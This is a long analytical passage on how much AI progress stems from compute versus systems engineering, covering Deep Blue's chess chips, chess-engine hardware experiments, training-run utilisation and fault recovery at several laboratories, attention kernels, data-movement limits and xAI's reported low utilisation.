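IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, credits the 1997 victory over Kasparov to "brute force computing power", which agrees with Sutton's account. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999) describes how his team obtained that power. Hsu had been designing chess machines since the mid-1980s, and three of them, ChipTest, Deep Thought and Deep Thought II, were among the strongest chess programs in the world before Deep Blue. IBM then spent three years on a new chess chip for the 1996 match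 against Kasparov. Deep Blue lost that match, and IBM substantially revised the chip for the 1997 match.

Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. In a typical twelve-ply search, where a ply is one move by one player, the processors searched the first eight plies and the chips searched the rest. The processors examined fewer than 1% of the positions, but they selected which lines of play to search more deeply and followed some of them for about 40 plies.

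Each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. It took about ten clock cycles per position because its circuits generated moves and evaluated the position in parallel. Hsu calculates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work on each position.

The special chips let Deep Blue search far more positions than it could have in software. The whole machine sustained 200 million positions a second. At 40,000 instructions per position, software would have had to run 8 trillion instructions a second to match it. If one of Deep Blue's 120-megahertz processors carried out one instruction per tick, IBM would have needed about 67,000 of them. The largest such machine that Hsu mentions had a little over 4,000. The real gap was probably smaller, since 40,000 is an upper figure, a processor could sometimes carry out several instructions at once, and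 a programmer would have chosen a simpler way of judging positions. But most of Deep Blue's computing power clearly came from the special chips.

The chips also spent much of their time idle. Together they could in theory have examined about a billion positions a second, five times what the machine sustained. Hsu writes that more software work could have made the system two to four times faster, but his team spent the time on chess knowledge instead.

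Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games of their 1996 match, but he then identified its weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded from this that speed was not enough. For the 1997 rematch, his team's first priority was to put as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible on the chip, and speed came second. The team could change how much weight the machine gave each feature of a position, and did so between games.

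The rematch machine was also twice as fast, according to *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, an archived Wikipedia article. Speed and knowledge increased together, so we can't tell from one match which of them beat Kasparov. A Deep Blue prototype had lost to Fritz, a commercial program for personal computers, according to the same article. That loss fits Hsu's view that speed was not enough, but a single game is weak evidence.

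Deep Blue is a weaker example for Sutton than his essay suggests, because its builders thought domain knowledge mattered more than another doubling of speed. It is a strong example of the need for systems engineering. However, the engineers did that work largely to get more computation, so crediting the win to compute and crediting it to engineering are partly the same claim.

Some of the gains came from a better search algorithm rather than from chips or chess knowledge. Alpha-beta pruning lets a program stop examining a move once it has found one good reply to it. If the program examines moves in the best order, it can search about twice as deep with the same amount of work. Hsu estimates that for a search the size of Deep Blue's, about 40 billion positions a move, pruning reduces the work by a factor of up to 40 billion. Buying more hardware could not have replaced it, but it is a general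 search method of the kind Sutton recommends.

### Old programs on new machines, and new programs on old ones

Chess allows a test that is impossible for most of AI, because old programs still run and anyone can play them against new ones. Players measure strength in Elo points. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

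so a lead of 200 points means a score of about 76%.

An experimenter who posts as Hippke on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, ran the first of these tests in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). "Hardware overhang" means that machines are powerful enough for some task but nobody has yet written good enough software. Hippke took Stockfish 8, a leading conventional chess program, and simulated 10,000 games between it, slower versions of it and older programs. He imitated slower machines by limiting how many positions the program could examine.

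When slowed to 68 million instructions a second, Stockfish played at Kasparov's level, about 2850 Elo. A 100-megahertz Intel 486, a desktop chip from 1994, runs about 70 million. Better software could therefore have beaten Kasparov on a desktop computer three years before Deep Blue did on a supercomputer. By Hsu's conversion, Deep Blue ran more than 100,000 times as many instructions a second as that 486. Hippke estimates that modern software's advantage over ordinary chess programs of the time was worth two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

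Hippke matched his limits to old machines through published benchmarks rather than running Stockfish on a real 486, so his dates may be off by up to two years. He also didn't reduce the memory to what a 1994 machine would have had. These errors are small compared with a factor of a hundred. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more serious reservation. He pointed out that developers had used large computers to produce some of the knowledge in modern programs, for example by having them play vast numbers of games. Some of what looks like better software is therefore the result of earlier compute.

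Christiano made this point in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), where he offered prizes for a fuller experiment. He proposed two matches to separate three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. In the first match, the old program runs on the old machine, and the experimenter finds how little compute the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on the new machine, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old program needs to catch up. Suppose the new program needs only a hundredth of the old machine's compute, but the old program would need ten thousand times the new machine's compute. The new program is then a hundred times more efficient at the old level of play, and the rest of its advantage comes from adaptation to bigger computers.

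In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, against a modern Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed only that the gap was very large. He then compared two closer versions, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good desktop processors had become about eight times faster at running Stockfish in those years, but the old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Hardware had therefore contributed three doublings of compute, and software the equivalent of five.

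He later returned to Rebel and ran 1,911 games between it and Stockfish 13 on rented servers. Rebel drew 18 and won none. From this he estimated a gap of 941 points, give or take 63, on equal hardware. Rebel's rating on a modern machine would then be 2689, up from 2415 on a 1994 Pentium.

| Comparison | Elo gained from hardware | Total Elo gap | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 to 13, ratings against many programs | 189 | 379 | 50% |
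| Stockfish 3 to 13, ratings from Stockfish playing itself | 189 | 631 | 30% |
| Rebel 6 on a 1994 chip to Stockfish 13 on a 2020 computer | 274 | 1,215 | 23% |

Software therefore accounts for half or more of the progress in all three comparisons. The Stockfish matches lasted 30 seconds or less, so the result may not hold for slow games. Hippke attributes the lower hardware share over the longer period to each doubling of compute adding fewer points than the one before. Rebel gained only 274 points on a machine about 200 times faster.

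The same data suggest that a better program also gains more from extra computation. Hippke found that Stockfish 13 was about level with Rebel when he limited Stockfish to 20,000 positions a move and gave Rebel 16 million. At 17.5 million, Stockfish was 941 points ahead. So Stockfish gained roughly 95 points for each doubling of positions examined, while Rebel gained about 36. Part of the difference arises because Stockfish started from a lower count, where each doubling helps more. The ratings also come from different lists. But Rebel's programmers had also never designed it for searches this large, and Christiano wanted to isolate this kind of adaptation to larger searches.

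If that is right, no single percentage can divide the credit, because the measured value of the hardware depends on which program runs on it. A faster machine seems to help Rebel fairly little and Stockfish a great deal.

Hippke's tests may understate the need to adapt software to new hardware. In a comment on Christiano's post, he noted that almost all chess programs before about 1996 either couldn't use several processor cores or used them badly. He ran Rebel and Stockfish on one core each, but on a whole modern processor, Rebel would have left most of the cores idle.

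Some better methods, however, depended on new hardware. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 Elo on a 1990s Pentium, although such programs can beat conventional ones on modern machines. Another commenter on Christiano's post gave a similar example from Go. KataGo, which relies on a trained network, plays at a strong amateur level even when it looks at a single line of play, and older programs can't match it even on large clusters. But nobody could have trained its network on the hardware of twenty years earlier.

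The results may not apply outside chess. A third commenter objected that chess is unusual because its programs improved through decades of small, chess-specific tricks. "Software" in these experiments also covers search rules, knowledge about positions and faster code. Only the last is systems engineering, and Hippke's figures do not separate it from the rest.

### A necessary condition and an explanation of growth

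According to *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey 2019), Andy Kitchen proposed a compromise soon after Brooks replied to Sutton, which was that progress requires both human ingenuity and massive compute. Few people would dispute this, but it doesn't settle what explains the growth in capability. Hooker's argument has the same limitation. She compares successful research to Tolstoy's happy families, where many things must go right and a single failure can spoil the result. If success has many necessary conditions, pointing out that engineering is one of them doesn't distinguish it from compute, data or electricity.

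A simple product shows the difference:

operations completed = number of chips × peak performance per chip × share of peak used × running time

If a run uses none of its chips' peak throughput, it completes no operations, so good engineering is necessary. But if a laboratory doubles its chips and still uses 40% of their peak throughput, the operations completed also double. On this simple accounting, the added chips explain all the growth, because the share of peak used, though still necessary, didn't change.

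That accounting can mislead because it assumes the share would have stayed at 40% without extra work. Suppose the old software would have used only 20% of the larger cluster. The laboratory would then have gained nothing from doubling its chips, so its engineers made the whole gain possible by keeping the share at 40%. Crediting engineering with growth therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened if the chips had multiplied and the engineering had stayed the same, not just evidence that the engineering was needed.

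The history of neural networks only partly meets this test. The main algorithms existed by 1989 and changed much less than the hardware did, so cheap parallel computation explains the timing better than any new idea about learning. GPU programmers made that computation usable. Without their work, others could have used thousands of CPUs, as Google did, but few could have afforded it. Engineering therefore opened the breakthrough to small teams and made it happen sooner, though nobody has measured by how many years.

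Deep Blue's engineers produced the growth in compute itself. Over about a decade, Hsu and his colleagues designed one chess machine after another, and IBM could not have bought equivalent hardware from anyone else. With only the 1986 designs, more money would have bought more of the old chips but not the 1997 machine. Engineering therefore explains the growth in this case, but only for a limited period. Hsu thought that a redesigned chip on a newer manufacturing process might let a desktop computer beat the champion, and Hippke's results suggest that better software would have made special chips unnecessary.

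Chess programs provide the cleanest test, because Hippke compared different software on the same machine. He found that human work on the software explained at least half of the progress over the periods he studied. But much of that work went into search methods and chess knowledge, which Sutton discusses. An unknown part went into making code run faster, which Sutton largely leaves out.

To show that systems engineering drives growth, critics need to compare two teams that have the same chips and training method and differ only in the quality of their systems work. Deep Blue and AlexNet don't provide this comparison, because in both cases the hardware, software and method changed together.

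## How much purchased computing power reaches the model

Systems engineers can raise both the MFU and the productive time of a training run. The compute that reaches the model is

delivered FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × MFU × run time × productive time

Suppose a laboratory trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, roughly the speed of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. If the chips ran at full speed the whole time, they would complete 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If they are productive 90% of the time with an MFU of 40%, the model gets 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. With the same productive time and an MFU of 11%, the figure that The Information reported for Elon Musk's company xAI, it gets 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which 27,500 chips could deliver at 40%.

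The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives every term of this formula for Reflection AI's language model Beam. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. MFU averaged 18%, and productive time was 77%. The product of these figures is about 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 14% of what the chips could have done. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the 23.4 billion parameters that Beam uses for each token, gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the published figures roughly agree.

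The formula covers only the chips assigned to one run. A company also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, so an even smaller share of the computing power it buys goes into training any one model.

### Arithmetic units waiting for memory

A chip keeps most of a model's numbers in a large memory beside the processor. It has to fetch them, do arithmetic on them and write the results back. Arithmetic has sped up much more than memory has. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) gives the figures for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Between 2017 and 2025, their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose fifty-fold, while memory bandwidth rose about tenfold. The 2017 chip could do 66 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, and the 2025 chip can do 316. A program therefore has to use each byte about five times as often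 to keep the newer chip busy.

Charles Leiserson and colleagues showed how much this kind of care can matter in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020). They multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core computer. A simple Python program took about seven hours. The same program in C, a language that runs closer to the hardware, was 47 times faster. They then used all the cores, divided the matrices into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory near each core, and used instructions that process several numbers at once. The final version took less than half a second, making it more than 60,000 times faster than the first, but it still reached only about 40% of the machine's peak speed. AI laboratories could not gain a factor of 60,000 today, because their engineers already use tuned libraries for matrix multiplication.

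Attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the others, needed similar treatment. The model computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the table of scores grows with the square of the text's length. Standard programs wrote this table to the large memory and read it back. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention, a kernel that processes the table in small tiles inside the chip without writing out the whole table. Its result is mathematically the same as that of the standard method. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, FlashAttention ran two to three times faster than the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used programming library.

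Engineers have since rewritten the kernel repeatedly. The second version divided the work better among the parts of a GPU, and the third adapted it to the H100 generation. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) explains why the next generation, Blackwell, required another rewrite. NVIDIA had doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, but not the speed of the unit that calculates exponentials, which attention uses to turn scores into weights. In each clock cycle, each of a Blackwell chip's many processors can do 8,192 matrix operations but only 16 exponentials. For a typical tile of 128 by 128 scores, both kinds of work take 1,024 cycles. On the H100, the matrix work would have taken 2,048 cycles and the exponentials 1,024, which gave programmers some slack that they don't have on Blackwell.

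FlashAttention-4 calculated some of the exponentials with a polynomial approximation on the chip's general arithmetic units. It also skipped some unnecessary steps and rearranged the rest so that both kinds of work run at once. Its kernel reached up to 71% of the chip's peak speed, and was up to 1.3 times as fast as the one in NVIDIA's library and up to 2.7 times as fast as one in Triton. The new chips do not support some of the instructions used in the third version, so engineers could not simply have moved it to them.

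Programmers are still tuning attention kernels. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that ran 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases, although it was slightly slower in one of the four types of calculation tested. Meanwhile, NVIDIA doubled the speed of the exponential unit in its B300 chip, which removed part of a problem that kernel programmers had only just worked around.

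These speed-ups apply only to the core of attention, so they shorten a training run only in proportion to the time it spends there. In Beam's pretraining, the core of attention accounted for about 2% of the operations, though possibly for more of the time. The whole run reached an MFU of 21% at its steady speed, compared with 71% for the best attention kernel.

### Chips waiting for one another

A large model and its training text are too much for one chip, so engineers divide the work among many. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different texts and then add up the adjustments each calculated. In tensor parallelism, chips split a single matrix multiplication and exchange partial results. Mixture-of-experts models must also send each token to the chips that hold the right part of the network.

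*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how much data such exchanges involve. When many chips add up their numbers, each chip has to receive about two numbers for every one it contributes. With data parallelism, each copy of a 405-billion-parameter model therefore receives about 810 billion numbers after every batch.

Distance slows the exchanges. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings. Messages between GPUs take seven times as long across racks as within one rack, and thirty times as long across buildings. Engineers reduce the delay by placing the chips that exchange data most often close together.

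They also overlap communication with calculation, so that a chip sends the results of one piece of work while it computes the next. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a strong reason to do this, because the links between its export-compliant H800 GPUs carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of the usual 900. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's engineers avoided tensor parallelism in training and wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which exchanges tokens between experts while the chips do other calculations.

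Overlapping communication with computation can save at most the time that communication would otherwise take. If communication took 15% of a run's time, hiding all of it would make the run about 18% faster. Larger clusters have more communication to hide, so they lose more time if nobody does the engineering to overlap it.

### Pipeline gaps

Engineers can also give each group of chips a few of the model's layers and pass the data along, as on an assembly line. The later groups have nothing to do when a batch starts, and the earlier ones have nothing to do when it ends. If there are *p* groups, and engineers cut the batch into *m* equal pieces, the idle share is

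(*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1)

With four groups and twelve pieces, chips are idle for 3/15, or 20%, of the time. In theory, cutting the batch into 36 pieces would reduce the idle share to about 8% and make the run 15% faster.

If the pieces become too small, a chip does less arithmetic with each byte it fetches, so closing the pipeline gaps can make the memory problem worse. A larger batch would avoid this, but beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch barely improves each update to the model. Engineers therefore have to tune the division of work, the batch size and the kernels together.

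Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that small tests often fail to reveal the best combination for a large cluster. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, keeps tuning while a model trains. Faults and deliberate changes split one job on 1,000 GPUs into 28 runs over ten days, and the job's MFU rose as engineers added faster kernels and adjusted the division of work.

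### Failures and restarts

In most large runs, all the chips have to finish a step before any can begin the next, so one broken chip stops the whole cluster. After a failure, engineers find the faulty machine, replace it, load the last checkpoint (a saved state of the run) and repeat the steps done since. They may also go back to an earlier checkpoint after a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error.

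Meta's training of Llama 3 made the problem widely known in 2024. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs, or about one every three hours.

Meta later kept productive time at 95–97% on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, but the same approach worked badly on a cluster three times as large. Salpekar and colleagues report that with about 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurred every 18 minutes and recovery took up to 10 minutes, which could leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. The larger cluster had more parts that could break and took longer to restart. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Meta's engineers measured these times after they had put a lot of work into faster restarts.

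They then divided the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. The others carry on, and the repaired group copies the current model from them when it rejoins. This cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised productive time to 80%.

At 96% productive time, 32,000 GPUs do the work of about 31,000 that never stop. With the old method, 100,000 GPUs would do the work of 44,000, so tripling the cluster would add only about 40% more useful work. With the new method, they do the work of 80,000. This comparison is close to the test Sutton's critics need, because it shows a larger cluster with and without the additional engineering.

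The comparison depends heavily on the 18-minute figure, which Meta's paper presents both as an estimate and as production data. On the 32,000-GPU job, Meta counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight GPUs, a cluster of 98,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes at that rate, and the old method would already have achieved about 80%. Perhaps the larger cluster was less reliable for its size, but the paper does not explain the difference. Meta also used only 256 GPUs to test how the new method affects model quality.

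Google took a similar approach with Gemini 2.5, which it trained on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre. Its report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Waiting for replacement machines would have delayed training by at least 10 minutes each time. Google's software instead lost only tens of seconds per failure, then continued without the failed part of the cluster at about 97% of normal speed.

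Google also had to handle silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without an error message. On earlier runs, engineers could take many hours to find the chip responsible. For Gemini 2.5, the software immediately repeated any suspicious step and compared the results, which usually identified a bad chip within minutes.

The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats or part of work that Google discarded, so roughly 89% of the time contributed to the final model. Jouppi and colleagues report a similar measure of 97% for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained at a smaller scale. The share of productive time fell slightly between the two models, even though Google's fault recovery had improved a great deal.

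ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to postponing the search for the exact fault, which would leave thousands of GPUs idle. ByteDance's software first replaces the whole group of suspect machines with spares that have already passed their checks.

Beam's pretraining job recovered from 103 interruptions. For the last fifth of the training steps, engineers restarted it with several fixes, including better fault detection and a different interval between checkpoints. Productive time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, so the same GPUs did 26% more training per day. The 92.3% figure covers only 3.4 days, so luck may have helped.

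A restart also slows a run after it has resumed. Beam typically took just under ten minutes to complete its first new step, then another 50 minutes to return to 95% of its normal speed. Reflection AI counts this slowdown in MFU rather than in productive time, which is why Beam's MFU averaged 18% but was 21% at a steady speed.

### Published utilisation figures

Developers have published MFU figures for very different models. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling machine learning systems, cites figures for Llama 3 and for PaLM, an earlier Google language model. Figures for smaller projects appear in *EngGPT2* (2026), *Mecellem Models* (2026), which covers models for Turkish law, and *Neurograf v1* (2026), which covers models for Romanian.

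| Model | Year | Chips | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | *MLSYSIM* |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 38–43% | *MLSYSIM* |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | A100 | 21% average, 31% at best | *EngGPT2* |
| Mecellem, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | 2026 | H100 | 19–21% | *Mecellem Models* |
| Neurograf, 0.56 to 3.2 billion parameters | 2026 | 4 H100 | 48–52% | *Neurograf v1* |
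| Beam, pretraining | 2026 | 6,144 B300-class | 21% steady, 18% average | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Beam, later training on very long texts | 2026 | B300-class | 7.7% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Most of the 2026 figures are about half those of PaLM and Llama 3. This doesn't show that engineers have become worse, because none of the 2026 models comes from one of the largest laboratories. Neurograf's high figure comes from a job on just four GPUs, which needed far less communication between GPUs.

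The developers also calculate MFU differently. Reflection AI leaves the core operations of attention out of its count, while some others include them. Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. MFU excludes this repeated work, but a related measure, hardware utilisation, includes it. PaLM reached 57.8% hardware utilisation.

Even the peak figure varies between papers. Zadouri and colleagues put the 16-bit peak of NVIDIA's GB200 at 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, whereas *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses 2,500. The higher figure would lower FlashAttention-4's 71% to 65%. The *Format-Aware Fusion* experiments also do some of their arithmetic in a faster four-bit format but still divide by the 16-bit peak, so the resulting percentage measures training speed rather than how busy the chip is.

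Getting a better model can also mean accepting a lower MFU. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses fewer than a twentieth of them for any token. That saves a lot of arithmetic, but the chips still have to store all the parameters and send tokens to the right ones. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) shows the trade-off in four runs on a small cluster of 64 GPUs. When the comparison counted only the model's own operations, a design that used fewer parameters per token had the lower loss over much of the run. Dividing those operations by MFU, to get the hardware time each design used, changed the result. A developer wants the lowest loss for its money, which the design with the highest MFU may not provide.

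### The ceiling on utilisation

MFU cannot exceed 100% when measured against a chip's true peak speed for the arithmetic used. This limit is a strong argument for those who credit compute. A laboratory that raised its MFU from 40% to 100% would get 2.5 times as much computation from the same chips, but could do so only once. More and better chips provide the same gain in just under seven months if training compute grows fivefold a year, and in less than eight months at the 4.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured.

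The gain available in practice is smaller, since even FlashAttention-4 reaches only 71% of peak on a carefully tuned operation. If a whole run could somehow match that, a laboratory at 40% would get 1.8 times as much compute, equal to about four months of growth. A laboratory at 11% would get 3.6 times as much by reaching 40%, equal to nearly ten months. But that gain too would happen only once, whereas a company can keep buying chips.

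This argument correctly limits how much more engineers can add to a run that already achieves 40%, but not how much they have already contributed or how much the laboratory would lose if they stopped. Leiserson's final program also ran at about 40% of peak. Tuning had already made it 60,000 times faster, even though further tuning could speed it up by at most another factor of 2.5.

Engineers also have to redo some of that work for each generation of hardware. Suppose a laboratory moves from 32,000 H100s to 100,000 Blackwell chips, each 2.25 times as fast, so that its peak performance rises sevenfold. Suppose also that productive time falls from 96% to 44%, as in Meta's account, and that the old software runs half as efficiently on the new chips, which is only an assumption. Delivered compute would then rise by a factor of just 1.6. Engineers who restored both figures would multiply it by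 4.4, well above the supposed ceiling of 2.5, but the laboratory's utilisation would only return to its earlier level.

Those who credit compute can answer that companies have kept up. Google, ByteDance and Meta have reported productive time above 90% on clusters of about 10,000 to 32,000 chips, and Meta recovered most of its loss at 100,000. Laboratories can also reuse each other's work. For example, the FlashAttention-4 team published its code, so others don't have to write the kernel themselves.

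Chip designers can reduce rework too. Jouppi and colleagues say that Google has kept the same basic TPU design since 2017, which makes it easier to tune software for each new chip. Over the same period, the largest cluster of these TPUs grew from 256 chips to 9,216. Some of the software rework therefore comes from how NVIDIA changes its chips, and a buyer whose chips change less between generations may have less of it.

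### Limits on moving data

Better software may no longer keep utilisation steady once training runs pass a certain size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a theoretical model of the largest run that developers could complete in three months with H100s and the training methods of 2024. They estimate that utilisation starts to fall at about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. At 40% MFU and 90% productive time, a three-month run of that size would need about 3.6 million of the chips in the earlier example. They expect that runs above about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP could not be completed in three months, however many chips the developer buys.

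The first limit comes from the way developers divide matrix multiplications among chips. A multiplication has three dimensions, so we can picture the work as a block and each chip's share as a smaller block. The volume of a share represents its arithmetic, and the surface represents the data the chip has to send and receive. With eight times as many chips, each share is half as long in every direction. It has an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the surface, so each operation requires twice as much data movement. Eventually the links between chips, or between a chip and its memory, can't carry the data fast enough.

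A developer could avoid this by giving the chips more work at a time, but that requires processing more text in each batch. As with pipeline gaps, enlarging the batch stops helping past a certain size. Beyond that size, a longer training run needs more batches, and each can start only after the previous one finishes.

This waiting leads to the second limit. Each batch also has to pass through the model's layers in order, and every layer adds a short delay, or latency, while data travels between chips and through memory. Adding chips can shorten the time spent on arithmetic but can't remove these delays. For a large enough run, the delays alone would take longer than three months.

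Better hardware would postpone both limits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation could stay high up to about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP if the fast links now sold for small groups of chips connected the whole cluster. They think improved links are unlikely to extend the range by more than a factor of a hundred. Further growth would need new learning algorithms that work with much larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers. They warn that both may be difficult.

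These limits are unproven, since nobody has a few million GPUs to test the model on. The model may be too optimistic, because it leaves out some of the data movement that attention requires. A developer willing to train for a year instead of three months could go further before reaching either limit.

The limits apply most directly to pretraining, where all the chips work on the same batch. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide because chips working on separate attempts at tasks need to exchange little data with each other, although they do need regular copies of the updated model. Reflection AI used about 10,500 GPUs for Beam's reinforcement learning, producing more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. If developers continue to move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, they could use far more chips before data movement stops them from adding more, but they would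 need different systems software.

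## Whether the same compute yields the same capability in different laboratories

If companies hire the engineers they need whenever they buy chips, laboratories with similar compute should end up with similarly capable models. But a laboratory may get few operations out of its chips, which is mainly a problem of systems engineering, or little capability out of those operations, which depends more on its data and training methods.

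Epoch AI has published figures that help assess the second possibility. It estimates the training compute of many models and combines their benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> (speculative) | 150.0 |
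| Qwen3-235B, July version | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 140.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 141.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 144.6 |

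The last six models, from five companies, used nearly the same compute and scored within six points of one another. Epoch equates eight points with about four months of progress, so the best and worst of the six are roughly three months apart, and their margins of error overlap. We would expect scores this close if the necessary know-how were widely available.

Grok 4 doesn't fit so well. Qwen3, which Alibaba released in the same month, used about a hundredth of the compute and scored only 1.6 points lower. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of its compute. Epoch labels the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and an estimate based on xAI's chips would be too high if xAI was using them inefficiently. But even if Grok 4 used less than a third of the estimated compute, it would still have used nearly thirty times as much as Qwen3.

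Poor utilisation can't explain that difference, because it reduces the number of operations used to train a model, not how much the model learns from each one. Data and research choices are more likely causes. A smaller developer can also benefit from compute that somebody else paid for by training its model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

### xAI

By spring 2026, xAI had about 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs. The Information reported that xAI's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) had been around 11% in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%, but called 11% appallingly low.

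Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had just become president of xAI, wrote the memo. According to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, he wrote that xAI was "clearly behind" its competitors and that the training performance of its computers was "embarrassingly low". He planned to improve it significantly within two months.

The leaked 11% seems to describe xAI's whole fleet, whereas the figures other developers publish describe single training runs. The Information points out that training comes in bursts, because researchers stop to study results before deciding what to do next. If xAI's runs reached 33% but occupied only a third of its GPUs at any time, the fleet would average 11%. In that case, the kernels would be fairly good, and the main problem would be scheduling or too few experiments ready to run.

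xAI was very good at another kind of engineering. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, wrote that the company had built its first large cluster, Colossus 1, in 122 days. For its second, Colossus 2, it installed about 200 megawatts of cooling in six months, which had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI fifteen months elsewhere. They expected xAI to overtake most of its rivals in computing power. Money and determination got xAI buildings, electricity and chips faster than anyone else could get them, but they did not get it good utilisation at the same speed.

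Speed may even have made utilisation worse. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, which says xAI took whatever chips it could get, so Colossus 1 contained about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s. In a synchronised run, the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones at every step.

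A rough calculation suggests that the waiting alone would have lowered utilization only slightly. H100s and H200s have about the same peak speed, and a GB200 is about 2.25 times as fast. If every chip got an equal share of the work and the GB200s waited for the rest, the cluster would lose about 10% of its peak performance. That would reduce an MFU of 40% to 36%, well above the reported 11%. The extra software work needed to support three kinds of chip may have lowered MFU more. Tom's Hardware applies the 11% figure to Colossus 1 alone, but The Information reported it for the whole company.

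Bad management is another possible cause of the low utilisation. In March 2026, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. By then nine of its eleven other co-founders had left, along with about a dozen senior engineers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). The last two had left by May (Wayt, 2026, *SpaceX and xAI*). Musk described the departures as part of a planned reorganisation. The departures could have caused the low utilisation, or poor management could have caused both. Either way, a company can lose engineering skill it once had, and replacing it takes time.

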